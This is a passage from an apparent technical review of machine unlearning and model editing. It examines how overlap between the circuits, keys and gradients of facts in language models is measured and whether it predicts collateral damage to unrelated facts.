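Damage to a fact can also grow large before an accuracy test detects it. Hu and colleagues repeatedly edited GPT-J with ROME and tracked its confidence in unrelated facts. That confidence declined as the edits continued, until the model lost the facts.

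The margin also affects the gradients. With two possible answers, the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. Before the update, this is about 0.02 for fact A and 0.27 for fact B. If the facts were otherwise alike, B's gradient would be about 15 times as long as A's, and its dot product with the forget gradient would be about 15 times as large, even with the same cosine. Facts that the model barely knows would then have large dot products and also fail easily, so dot products could predict failures even when the real cause is the model's low initial confidence.

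On TOFU, scores based on Zhao and colleagues' overlap formula helped predict which retain examples unlearning would disturb most, but each example's initial loss and gradient size predicted this about as well. A convincing test of mechanism overlap would therefore need to compare benign facts that the model knew equally well before the update.

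## How is mechanism overlap measured, and how much do facts share?

Researchers measure mechanism overlap by comparing circuits, internal vectors or gradients, but they have not agreed on a single measure. The same two facts can score high on one measure and low on another.

### Comparing two circuits

If each circuit is a set of components or connections, the simplest measure is the Jaccard overlap:

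J = number in both circuits / number in at least one circuit

Jaccard overlap runs from 0 for circuits with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. Suppose a model has 50 connections, and the circuits for two facts are {a, b, c, d, e} and {a, b, c, f, g}. They share three of the seven connections that appear in either, so their overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43. Two random sets of five connections would share half a connection on average, and their overlap would average about 0.06.

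The overlap expected by chance depends on circuit size. If two circuits each contain a random share p of a large model, their Jaccard overlap J is about p/(2 − p), which is 0.026 for 5% circuits and 0.33 for 50% circuits. An overlap of 0.3 would therefore be far above chance for the smaller circuits and slightly below it for the larger ones.

Jaccard overlap ignores how much each connection matters. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reforming the Mechanism*, compare circuits for patterns of logical reasoning with three distances that use the attribution scores as weights. The first is one minus the weighted Jaccard overlap, which is

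Σ min(w_A, w_B) / Σ max(w_A, w_B)

where w_A and w_B are a connection's weights in the two circuits. Suppose circuit A has weights of 4, 2 and 1 on connections a, b and c, and circuit B has a weight of 2 on each of a, b and d. The smaller weights add up to 4 and the larger ones to 9, so the overlap is 0.44 and the distance 0.56.

The second is a weighted edit distance, which adds up the differences between the weights and divides by the same total. In the example, this is (2 + 0 + 1 + 2)/9 = 0.56 again. The two distances are always equal, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, because the difference between two numbers is the larger minus the smaller. A correlation with both distances is therefore only one piece of evidence.

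The third measure, optimal-transport distance, is the minimum total effort needed to turn one circuit's weights into the other's by moving weight between connections. The effort can depend on how far apart the connections are in the model. Suppose three circuits each consist of one connection, two leading into different heads in layer 16 and the third into a head in layer 2. Every pair has a Jaccard overlap of 0, but transport distance can put the two layer-16 circuits close together. However, heads in the same layer have separate parameters, so an update to one need not affect the other. Transport distance also ignores the total strength of each circuit, because it first rescales each circuit's weights to add up to 1.

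None of these measures considers what a connection carries. Two facts may use the same attention head to move quite different information.

### Comparing keys, hidden states and gradients

The cosine between two vectors x and y is x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖). It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Researchers can apply it to the keys that two facts produce in an MLP layer, to their hidden states (the vectors in the residual stream), or to their gradients.

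The cosine between keys does not measure what the layer returns for them. For example, the prompts "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Michael Jordan was born in" have the same key at "Jordan" in every layer, because a transformer's activations there cannot depend on later words. The cosine is therefore exactly 1, as it would be for any two facts about Jordan in prompts that open with his name.

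Gradient similarity can separate such facts. Let u be the gradient of the loss with respect to an MLP layer's output at one token, and let k be the key. The gradient for the layer's second matrix is then u kᵀ, and for two facts f and b,

gradient cosine = cosine(u_f, u_b) × cosine(k_f, k_b)

The keys for Jordan's sport and birthplace are identical, so their cosine is 1. If the cosine between the output gradients is 0.2, the gradient similarity is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. With several tokens, the dot product of the gradients becomes a sum over pairs of positions. Gradient similarity is the measure closest to the one-step formula for damage, but it omits the lengths of the gradients and any change in them during unlearning.

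Hidden states are cheaper to compare, but they are the weakest guide to shared weights because they also reflect similar content.

### Comparing whole domains

Measuring entanglement between two bodies of knowledge requires comparing groups of vectors. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) sample 1,024 blocks of Wikipedia text from a pair of domains, such as biology and unrelated topics. They average the final-layer hidden states over each block and scale the result to length 1, then compare the two domains' sets of vectors in three ways.

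The variance entanglement score compares the spread within each domain with the separation between the domains. A lower score means less entanglement.

Maximum mean discrepancy uses a similarity function that is high for nearby points and falls towards zero with distance. Its square is

average similarity within domain 1 + average similarity within domain 2 − 2 × average similarity between them

If these averages are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 0.8 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.3. The result would be zero if the domains had the same distribution of points, so here a higher value means less entanglement. The third measure, sliced Wasserstein distance, projects both clouds onto random directions (512 in this study) and averages the squared transport distance between the projections.

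The three measures have no common scale, and Wybitul and colleagues warn that absolute values are not comparable between pairs of domains. They report only how much each value changes between versions of a model. All three measures use vectors averaged over blocks of up to 1,024 tokens, so a fact that the model looks up at a single name hardly affects the average. The measures describe the texts' final-layer vectors. They don't show which weights the model used to produce them, and they give no score for an individual fact.

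### How much circuits share

In their work on MCircKE, Zhao and colleagues compared 200 circuits from GPT-2 Large, each built from the 3,000 highest-scoring connections for one multi-step factual question. They calculated the Jaccard overlap between the sets of components in all 19,900 pairs of circuits, and compared each pair with two random sets of the same sizes. They describe the circuits as overlapping substantially more than the random sets, but don't give an average. They suggest that reusing parts of circuits across facts could save time in editing.

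Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, measured circuits made of individual weights in the smallest GPT-2. For each of several classification datasets, they learned a mask that keeps a fixed share of the weights, training the masked model to reproduce the full model's predictions. One dataset contains statements to classify as true or false, such as "A cat is a kind of animal". Others test grammar or traits such as risk aversion.

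Ge and colleagues report the share of one circuit's weights that also belong to the other. For circuits of equal size, a share s corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of s/(2 − s), which gives the last two columns here:

| Circuit size | Shared weights | Expected by chance | Jaccard overlap | Jaccard by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the model | 13–18% | 5% | 0.07–0.10 | 0.026 |
| 50% of the model | 58–61% | 50% | 0.41–0.44 | 0.33 |

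Whether small or large circuits share more depends on how we correct for chance. Small circuits share about three times as much as random ones, while large circuits share only 1.2 times as much. But large circuits could never exceed twice the chance level. As a fraction of the possible gain over chance, large circuits share more, at 16–22% compared with 8–14% for small ones.

These circuits belong to whole datasets, so the figures do not measure how much two facts share. Overlap also did not simply follow subject matter. Ge and colleagues note that two closely related grammar datasets sometimes had noticeably different circuits, while the risk-aversion circuit overlapped with the others more than most circuits did.

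### The problem of common machinery

A comparison with random sets shows that circuits overlap more than chance would predict, but most of the overlap may be components that the model uses for every fact. Suppose a model has 100 components and every fact uses ten. Eight of the ten, such as the heads that extract answers, are the same for all facts, and the other two vary.

| Pair of facts | Jaccard overlap | Overlap without the eight common components |
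|---|---|---|
| Share one of their two other components | 9/11 = 0.82 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Share neither | 8/12 = 0.67 | 0 |

Random sets of ten would overlap by only about 0.05, so both pairs look closely related. Predicting side effects would require a difference between the two pairs' overlaps, and that difference is small until we remove the common components.

Most of the GPT-2 Large circuits may well use some of the same components. When Zhao and colleagues averaged the attribution scores over 100 questions, three regions stood out: the early MLP layers, a group of MLPs around layers 17 to 22, and heads and MLPs in the last few layers. Their baseline uses random sets in which every component is equally likely to appear, so any component that most circuits use raises the real overlap above the baseline. A stricter baseline would draw each component as often as it appears in real circuits.

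A measure can also discount common components gradually. Search engines use a formula that gives little weight to words that occur in most documents, and the same formula would work here. With 200 circuits, a component that appears in n of them would get the weight log(200/n), which is 0 for a component in every circuit and 4.6 for one in only two.

Cosines can similarly be high because of a component that every fact shares. The vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9, which comes from the first coordinate. If every fact has a 3 there, subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0. The whitening that Hu and colleagues apply to keys has a related effect, since it shrinks the directions that many keys share.

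Counting shared weights can understate how much mechanism facts share, as well as overstate it. In the 5% circuits, Ge and colleagues' masks kept about 37% of the weights in the normalisation layers, which rescale the vectors entering other layers, compared with 4–5% of those in attention and MLP layers. Normalisation layers hold fewer than 40,000 of the model's roughly 124 million weights, so even if two circuits kept the same ones, their overlap would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points. Yet changing a normalisation weight could affect every fact, because it acts on every token the model processes.

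Discounted overlap is more useful for predicting which facts an update will damage more than others, while raw overlap is relevant to the average damage. If an update damages an extraction head that all facts use, all of them are at risk, and a measure that leaves out the head won't reflect that.

### Circuit size, wording and attribution method

The overlap score for two facts also depends on how many connections the researcher keeps. Suppose the highest-scoring connections for one fact are a, b, c and d, in that order, and those for another are a, e, b and c. Keeping one connection per fact gives an overlap of 1, keeping two gives 1/3, and keeping four gives 3/5.

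The data don't determine how many connections a circuit should include. Zhao and colleagues tried circuits of 100 to 4,000 connections in GPT-2 Large and found that editing performance levelled off beyond about 2,000, which leaves a wide range of reasonable sizes. They acknowledge that complex facts may need larger circuits than simple ones, so a fixed size could include irrelevant connections for one fact and omit necessary ones for another.

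Comparing two circuits reveals little about the model if they don't explain even their own data, which may happen when a circuit is too small or badly chosen. Researchers test for this by measuring faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that the circuit recovers on its own. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that 17 of 59 circuits found with edge attribution patching, each keeping 5% of connections, scored below 0.3 on the data used to find them. All 69 circuits found with EAP-IG, the gradient-averaging version that MCircKE uses, scored above 0.3, with a median of 0.90.

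Two researchers could build different circuits from the same scores, because a circuit depends on the rule for choosing connections as well as on how many are kept. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that keeping the highest-scoring connections often leaves components with no incoming or no outgoing connections, and those components then have to be pruned. They use a greedy search to avoid this.

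*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that different prompt templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, and recommends analysing them separately. Two facts could therefore appear to have little overlap only because their prompts use different templates. Using one template for every fact avoids this, but some of the measured overlap may then come from the shared template.

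In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that the effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small varied widely even among prompts of the same kind, and even when they measured it exactly, by patching. Approximate methods added further noise. When they varied several choices of method at once for a single task in the same model, including how to estimate the effects and how to prune connections, they obtained many different circuits, and no method gave consistently more stable ones. Averaging over many prompts reduces the variation between prompts, but a single fact may have only a few natural phrasings.

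### Different circuits that do the same job

Low overlap does not necessarily mean that a model uses different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five Pythia models on a copying task, in which the model has to predict D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control, and used automated circuit discovery to extract three circuits per condition in each model.

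The 75 circuits differed between word-frequency bands, but this may not mean that the models handle rare and common words separately. Connections found only in one band's circuit also improved performance on the other bands. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Repeated extractions within the same band also gave different circuits that worked equally well. A proposed explanation is that the model has redundant routes, and small differences in the data affect which ones the extraction algorithm keeps.

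To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six of these models, direct tests confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the circuits differed in function as well as structure. The main experiments used copying, and a smaller replication used grammar, so it is unclear how far facts behave the same way. Similar results for facts are plausible because Hochman and colleagues found redundancy in factual recall.

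The overlap between two facts therefore needs a second baseline, which is the overlap between extractions from different phrasings of the same fact. If circuits for the same fact overlap by 0.40 and circuits for different facts by 0.35, most of the apparent difference between facts is noise. Chen, Cao and colleagues found low consistency across phrasings, which suggests that this noise could be a serious problem for individual neurons. Whole layers and heads should give more stable results, but facts share so many of them that they are less useful for telling facts apart.

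## Does measured overlap predict which facts are damaged?

Su and colleagues used text features alone to explain at least half of the variation in damage to whole sets of passages. A measure of mechanism overlap has to predict damage better than this, ideally for individual facts. Much of the relevant evidence comes from model editing, where researchers call the effect of one edit on other facts a ripple effect.

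### Gradient similarity and wanted changes

Some ripple effects are wanted. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the model should also change its answer about the language he speaks, from English to Arabic. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tested whether gradient similarity predicts when this happens. Suppose the edited fact has question q₁ and answer a₁, and a related fact has question q₂ and answer a₂. Their score is

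GradSim = cosine(∇P(a₁ | q₁), ∇P(a₂ | q₂))

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights.

GradSim was tested on GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, edited with ROME and MEMIT. The edits came from RippleEdits, a benchmark that pairs each edit with questions about other facts. One measure was how many of 50 sampled answers to each related question contained the right answer. The others were the change in the right answer's log-probability, and that change as a fraction of the change for the edited fact. GradSim correlated positively with all these measures, with a highest correlation of 0.85.

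Qin and colleagues' plots show two clusters of points, which they think are successful and unsuccessful edits. Two clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim is unrelated to the outcome within each one, so the correlation of 0.85 may overstate how well GradSim ranks one related fact against another.

More importantly for unlearning, these correlations are about facts that should change. RippleEdits also has two kinds of question about facts that are logically independent of the edit and should not change. For these, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the answer's log-probability. They take this to confirm that GradSim is relevant only where knowledge is supposed to change. But an edit changes the weights regardless of which facts are meant to change. If GradSim measured how much storage two facts share, it should predict unwanted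 changes as well as wanted ones.

The independent facts may have changed too little for any score to predict the differences. GradSim may also use the wrong gradient. It uses the gradient of the original answer, "United States", but the edit raises the probability of "Syria", so the one-step estimate of damage would use the gradient of "Syria".

In two of the reported failures, similar gradients did accompany unwanted changes. After the edit, the models completed "Leonardo is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients for the original and negated facts were very similar. The models also tended to say "Syria" when asked which language he speaks, and the gradient for that wrong answer was closer to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was. But the original and negated prompts differ by only one word, so measuring text similarity would have revealed the same risk.

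Qin and colleagues also compared gradients for three wordings of one fact in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and found that the gradients' size was distributed across the 32 layers in much the same way for each wording. Two gradients can be equally large in every layer and still point in different directions, so this doesn't show that the cosine is stable when the wording changes. They say they have shown only a correlation, not that gradient similarity causes an edit to spread.

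### Closeness of keys and unwanted changes

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured wanted and unwanted changes separately in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. They applied five editing methods to GPT-J, making one edit at a time. For each edit, they assembled facts that should change with it and facts about the same subject that should not. For instance, if an edit changes the US president from Biden to Trump, the First Lady should change too, but the capital and the currency should stay the same.

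Damage here is the share of the second group that the model answered correctly before the edit and wrongly afterwards. It averaged 64.7%, ranging from 54.5% for GLAME, a method that uses a knowledge graph, to 71.2% for AlphaEdit. ROME damaged 65.9%. These losses are much larger than ROME's on CounterFact, where the neighbourhood score fell by less than three points. This is probably because CounterFact's neighbours are about other subjects, while these facts are about the edited one. A ROME edit acts on the subject's key, so it changes the layer's output for every fact that the model looks up with that key. AlphaEdit's null space doesn't protect these facts either, because the edit has to change this key's value.

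Huang and colleagues then calculated three properties of each edit before making it:

- the average cosine between the key of the edited fact and the keys of the facts in each group
- the average cosine between their gradients, using only the weights of the edited layer
- the density of the preserved facts, which is 1 divided by the average squared distance of their keys from the mean key.

They sorted the edits by each property into three equal groups and compared the groups' average damage. Damage increased as the preserved facts' keys got closer to the edited key, and most clearly with density. Gradient similarity was less strongly associated with damage, although for most methods higher similarity went with more of the wanted changes. This agrees with the null result from Qin and colleagues, but both studies used edits from RippleEdits and included ROME and MEMIT among their methods.

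Keys and gradients may differ here because these edits are large. When a ROME edit changes the edited key's value by r, it changes another key's value by r times the overlap between the two keys. Suppose moving a benign fact's value along r doesn't change its loss to first order, so its gradient similarity to the edited fact is zero. If r has length 1 and the loss has a second derivative of 4 along r, the loss still rises by ½ × 4 × 0.9² = 1.62 when the key overlap is 0.9, but by only 0.02 when the overlap is 0.1. Gradient similarity is zero in both cases, so only key overlap distinguishes them. Neither study tested unlearning by many small gradient steps, which may behave differently.

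The results are averages for each edit, so they cannot show which facts an edit will damage. Suppose an edit has two preserved facts, with key cosines of 0.9 and 0.1, and the model loses one of them. The average cosine is 0.5 and the damage is 50% whichever fact the model loses. Across many edits, average cosine could correlate positively with average damage even if the cosines did not predict which facts the model lost within each edit.

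Density is also hard to interpret because it measures how close the preserved facts are to one another, not how close they are to the edited fact. The preserved facts all share the edited subject, so the keys in a dense group may also be close to the edited key. Huang and colleagues sorted the edits by one property at a time, which does not rule this out.

The wording of the prompts might affect both measures. If the keys come from the subject's last token, as in ROME, the cosine between the keys for two facts about the same subject could be below 1 only when other words precede the name, as in "The capital of the United States is". Huang and colleagues describe all their associations as correlational.

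### Circuit distance between patterns of reasoning

Lei and colleagues make a stronger claim about circuits. According to what they call the Circuit-Interference Law, editing one pattern of reasoning affects another in proportion to the overlap between their circuits. They tested this on Qwen-2.5-3B with patterns of propositional logic, such as "if A then B; B is false; therefore A is false".

1. They used edge attribution patching on ten examples of each pattern and kept the highest-scoring 5% of connections. The corrupted version of each question asked about a variable in the premises instead of the conclusion. Connections that the model uses only to read the premises should therefore tend to cancel out.
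2. They calculated the distance between every two circuits.
3. They fine-tuned the model on a few examples of pattern A and measured its accuracy on pattern B before and after.

Their measure of interference is

|accuracy on B after the edit − accuracy on B before|

On average, interference was lower when the circuits were further apart. This held for all three distance measures, two of which are nearly identical, and the correlation stayed negative when the amount of editing, the random seed and the data sample changed.

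Because the formula takes the absolute value of the change in accuracy, an edit that raises accuracy on pattern B from 60% to 70% gets the same score as one that lowers it from 60% to 50%. The unedited model answered only 60.7% of the easiest questions and 45.1% of the hardest correctly, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Some of the interference between similar circuits could therefore be helpful, with the model applying what it learned about one pattern to another. To predict side effects, a study would have to count only losses or keep the sign of the change.

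A negative slope also does not establish proportionality, where circuits with half the overlap would interfere half as much. Circuit distance is symmetric, but editing A may affect B more than editing B affects A. The pairs are not independent either, because every pattern belongs to many of them. The easiest level seems to contain six patterns (360 questions, 60 per pattern), which would give only 15 distances for 30 directed effects.

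Lei and colleagues don't compare circuit distance with a simpler measure, such as the similarity of the logical formulas. Patterns with similar premises would produce similar prompts, which might explain both the similar circuits and the interference.

### Reshaping circuits before an edit

If overlap produces interference, reducing the overlap between circuits before an edit should reduce the interference. Lei and colleagues tried this with REdit, which first calculates a list of connection scores for each pattern. It then trains the model to make the lists similar for different examples of the same pattern and dissimilar for different patterns. To limit the damage from this training, a penalty keeps the model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy, and a projection removes half of the part of each update that would change the loss on the current examples. After this training, an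 ordinary LoRA edit changes the chosen pattern.

The table gives the results for Qwen-2.5-3B. Generality is accuracy on other examples of the edited pattern, and locality is the share of previously correct answers on other patterns that stay correct.

| Method | Easy: generality | Easy: locality | Medium: generality | Medium: locality | Hard: generality | Hard: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
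| LoRA | 63.8% | 84.9% | 58.4% | 91.5% | 50.1% | 92.3% |
| ROME | 67.8% | 89.8% | 61.3% | 93.1% | 51.5% | 94.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 67.9% | 87.0% | 58.8% | 93.3% | 54.2% | 92.2% |
| REdit | 74.1% | 94.3% | 64.8% | 94.3% | 55.0% | 94.4% |

Compared with LoRA alone, REdit improved locality by 9.4 points on the easy patterns but by only 2.8 and 2.1 points on the others. (The paper reports a largest relative improvement of 12.2%, but the scores in the table give 11.1%.) On a smaller model, Gemma-3-1B, locality rose from 76.3% to 80.6% on the easy patterns and from 87.0% to 87.3% on the hard ones.

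Part of the improvement came from two protections used alongside the training that separates circuits. On the easy patterns, locality fell to 90.1% without the penalty on changed predictions and to 89.5% without the projection, so removing either one lost more than four of the 9.4 points gained. Lei and colleagues do not report a run with both protections but without the training that separates circuits. They also found that reshaping made the model slightly more accurate before any edit, which could explain part of the gain in generality.

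After reshaping, circuits for different reasoning patterns were further apart and edits interfered less, as the proposed law predicts. But facts may behave differently, because a fact depends on looking up a particular subject, while a reasoning pattern applies to any subject.

### Internal similarity after unlearning

*GONE* tests benign facts after unlearning, which is closer to the claim about side effects. The benchmark takes its facts from two knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between entities. The benign facts, called retain facts, share a subject with the forgotten fact but have no short chain of links to the forgotten answer. For example, if the model has to forget that Einstein won the Nobel Prize, a retain fact might be his place of birth.

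For each retain fact, the study calculated the average cosine between its internal vector and those of the forgotten facts. The cosines had a mean of 0.55, and only 1.6% were above 0.8. The study then sorted the facts into quarters and compared the two extremes in a Llama-3-8B model:

| Retain facts | Average cosine | Probability of the correct answer after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Least similar quarter | 0.48 | 0.85 |
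| Most similar quarter | 0.61 | 0.75 |

*GONE* interprets the 10-point gap as evidence that damage falls mainly on facts with similar vectors. But the table shows only probabilities after unlearning. If the two quarters had started at 0.96 and 0.86, each would have lost 0.11, and similarity would have had no relation to the damage. The benchmark includes only questions the model could answer before unlearning, but correct answers can still differ a good deal in probability.

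Comparing only the extremes may also hide an uneven trend. NEDS, the study's own unlearning method, has an average retain probability of 0.852. If the quarters come from the same run, the middle two must average about 0.90, because (4 × 0.852 − 0.85 − 0.75) / 2 = 0.904. The least similar facts would then have a lower probability than moderately similar ones have on average.

NEDS could also have weakened the relationship. It combines NPO with ordinary training on up to ten facts close to each forgotten fact, so it protects material similar to the forget set. The gap might be wider for a method without this protection. Either way, hidden states reflect similar content as well as shared mechanisms, and the study doesn't separate the two.

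### Highly connected facts in the forget set

Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, study which facts a model can still recall after an update meant to remove them, rather than which other facts the update damages. The forget sets cover the Harry Potter books and US senators from 2000 to 2010. For each set, they built a graph that links people, places and other entities mentioned together in the source text.

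Their main measure of entanglement depends on the entities that a prompt mentions:

score = Σ (number of mentions) × 0.85^(number of links to the nearest central entity)

Prompts score higher when they contain more names and when those names are closer to the central ones. For example, a prompt that mentions Harry once and a character two links away once would score 1 + 0.85² = 1.72. Shah and colleagues calculate this score, which they call entanglement, from text alone, so it doesn't measure mechanism overlap inside the model.

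They tested 1,200 prompts for each subject on four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights, using two unlearning methods. WHP, which Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich developed in 2023, trains the model to give generic continuations instead of the original facts. The other method combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on a retain set. The table shows the range of correlations between entanglement and recall.

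| Model | Correlation with recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| After WHP | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| After gradient ascent with the penalty | −0.25 to −0.14 |

After gradient ascent, models were less likely to answer prompts about highly connected facts correctly, in all eight combinations of subject and model. Shah and colleagues suggest that these facts share weights with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages the shared weights each time it acts on one of the others. By the same reasoning, benign facts that use those weights should also be at risk, but they did not test any.

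Some of their other results don't fit the negative correlation. They rewrote each question in several styles, and the version that appealed to authority ("As a Hogwarts records official, can you confirm…") had the highest average entanglement. After gradient ascent, this version produced more correct answers than the plain question in all eight combinations, by 5 to 17 percentage points, when it should have produced fewer if higher entanglement lowers recall. The wording may affect recall independently of entanglement, which is a problem for any measure that depends on wording.

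They also rewrote 200 prompts per subject to name more or fewer entities without changing the question. After gradient ascent, recall fell from 13% to 4% when they raised a prompt's entanglement and rose from 37% to 62% when they lowered it. Both changes are in the predicted direction. However, before rewriting, the prompts with high entanglement had higher recall (37%) than those with low entanglement (13%), the reverse of the overall correlation. Adding or removing a name can also add or remove a clue to the answer.

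Shah and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a model would recall a fact, and the best reached an AUC of 0.834 on new prompts. The inputs included the model's size and its unlearning method, if any. A classifier can do fairly well just by learning that models recall less after unlearning, so the AUC does not show how much entanglement adds to the prediction.

Cheng and colleagues, also writing in 2026, use circuits to estimate how difficult a fact will be to unlearn. They treat entanglement as a barrier to forgetting, and Shah and colleagues contrast this view with their own results for gradient ascent. A difficulty score could help a developer decide how strong an update needs to be, but it wouldn't identify which benign facts a stronger update would damage.

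### Other explanations for a correlation

Facts with similar mechanisms also tend to be similar in other ways. They may share a subject or a question format, and Chang and Lee argue that format can matter more. Circuits extracted from two prompts with the same template will both include the components that process the template. An update may damage both facts because of this shared template, even if the model looks them up in different places.

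A calculation shows how much of a correlation this could explain. Suppose overlap has a correlation of 0.50 with damage and 0.70 with text similarity, and text similarity has a correlation of 0.65 with damage. The partial correlation between overlap and damage, which removes the linear effect of text similarity from both, is

(0.50 − 0.70 × 0.65) / √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.65²)) ≈ 0.08

Almost none of the original correlation of 0.50 remains. If the correlation between text similarity and damage were 0.30, the partial correlation would be 0.43, and overlap would add a good deal of information that the text does not provide.

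The model's confidence could have a similar effect. If the model has never properly learned a little-known player's sport, it may guess from the name or nationality, using components that it also uses for many other players. The circuit for that answer would then overlap with many others. The answer would also have a small margin, so the model could lose it after a minor change. Overlap would appear to predict the loss even if the small margin caused it.

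Models usually know facts better when they are common in the training data, and common entities may also have more connections to the forget set. In Shah and colleagues' study, the central entities were mainly the most prominent characters and the senators mentioned most often, so their entanglement score partly measures prominence. Qin and colleagues mostly used popular entities, which reduces the differences in how well the model knows the facts but does not measure them.

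None of these five studies tests whether an overlap measure improves predictions for individual benign facts after accounting for text similarity, confidence and frequency. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail come closest, though they did not test circuits. They found on TOFU that an example's initial loss and gradient size predicted disturbance about as well as their overlap formula did.

Statistically controlling for text similarity with an embedding can make overlap seem more useful than it is, because embeddings capture similarity imperfectly and some of its effect can remain. Overlap can also seem less useful than it is if the measure is noisy, as circuits for individual facts probably are. Similar text may also lead a model to use the same components, which then transmit the damage. Overlap would then help explain the damage but add little to a prediction based on text.

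### A test for individual benign facts

An experiment like the one by Su and colleagues could test overlap if it measured damage to individual facts instead of sets of passages.

1. Choose several thousand benign facts that the model answers correctly in at least three wordings, and record the margin of each answer. Estimate how often each fact occurs in the training data, which is easiest for models whose training data are public.
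2. For every forget set and benign fact, calculate the similarity of their subjects and of their wording. Calculate mechanism overlap in several ways, including key cosine, gradient similarity and circuit overlap without the components that nearly all facts use.
3. Find pairs of benign facts that match closely on text similarity, margin and frequency but differ in their overlap with the forget set.
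4. Unlearn each forget set with several objectives and random seeds, stopping every run at the same level of forgetting.
5. Measure the change in every benign fact's margin, keeping the sign, and check whether the model still gives the right answer in each wording.

All overlap must be measured on the model before unlearning, or it would not be a prediction. The measures should also cover only the weights that the update can change. If a mask restricts the update to the lookup MLPs, connections between extraction heads that two facts share should not count as overlap.

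The matched pairs provide the simplest test. For example, after an update meant to remove the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball, researchers could compare two other basketball players whom the model knew equally well and whose descriptions were equally similar to Jordan's. If overlap has no predictive value beyond the matched features, the model's knowledge of the player with more overlap should be damaged more in about half of such pairs.

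Testing every benign fact against every forget set also makes it possible to separate fragile facts from facts at risk from a particular update. Suppose two facts lose these amounts of margin:

| | After forget set 1 | After forget set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Fact B | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Fact A loses 1.75 on average and fact B 1.05, so fact A is more fragile whichever set the update removes. But fact A loses more after set 1, and fact B loses more after set 2. An overlap measure should predict this pattern by giving higher scores to A with set 1 and to B with set 2. A measure that only identifies fact A as fragile has found a general weakness, which the initial margin might reveal with less computation.

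For the full data, researchers could train one predictor on text similarity, margin, frequency and similarity to the retain set, and another on the same features plus overlap. The forget sets and benign facts used for testing should both be new to the predictors. Otherwise a predictor could learn which facts are fragile during training and reuse that information in testing. Uncertainty estimates should treat forget sets and facts as the independent units, because 100 forget sets and 3,000 facts would give 300,000 combinations but far fewer independent observations.

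Repeated runs would show how accurate any prediction could be. If the damage to each fact has a correlation of 0.6 between two runs that differ only in their random seed, even a perfect measure of each fact's average risk could reach a correlation of only √0.6, or about 0.77, with the damage in a single run. An overlap measure that fell well short of that might still be useful if it did better than the text-based predictor.

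Overlap with the forget set is most likely to predict damage when the unlearning objective is gradient ascent, because the retain data in other objectives may protect some facts with high overlap. Researchers would therefore need to report separately for each objective how much overlap improves prediction. An average could hide that overlap helps a lot for gradient ascent but not at all for the methods developers are more likely to use.

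## Does overlap cause the damage?

A correlation across facts cannot show that overlap causes damage, because researchers did not set how much any two facts overlap, and facts with more overlap may differ from others in ways that statistical controls miss.

A causal test has to change the overlap while keeping the facts and the unlearning update the same. If the update then damages a fact more in a model where that fact shares more mechanisms with the forget set, the fact's wording and its frequency in the training data cannot explain the difference. Lei and colleagues tried something similar by reshaping circuits before an edit, but they studied patterns of reasoning, and other parts of their method also reduced interference. A more direct approach is to control where a model stores a topic during training.

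### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to control which examples change which weights. The experimenter gives each example its own mask, which can block the gradient along chosen paths as it travels back through the network. The prediction still uses the whole network. LACUNA used masks in a similar way to plant personal data in known weights.

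Cloud and colleagues make a topic removable by adding neurons to several layers and routing text on the topic to them during training. They then delete these neurons and briefly retrain the rest of the model. They tried this with children's stories that mention forests or trees. When only some of these stories were labelled, deleting the neurons removed more of the topic than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. They attribute this to what they call absorption, in which the added neurons learn features from the labelled stories that are useful for the whole topic. The neurons then contribute to predictions on unlabelled stories too, which leaves less error for other weights to correct.

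Routing did not fully separate a topic from everything else. In a model with 700 million weights, the team routed 20 words and word pieces related to virology to reserved neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages. The team then repaired the model with a little ordinary text and retrained it on two of the biology papers. The loss ended 0.18 above its original level on biology papers and 0.03 above it on the web pages. The repair text was more varied than the two papers, so this comparison probably makes the removal look more lasting than it was.

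### Selective gradient masking

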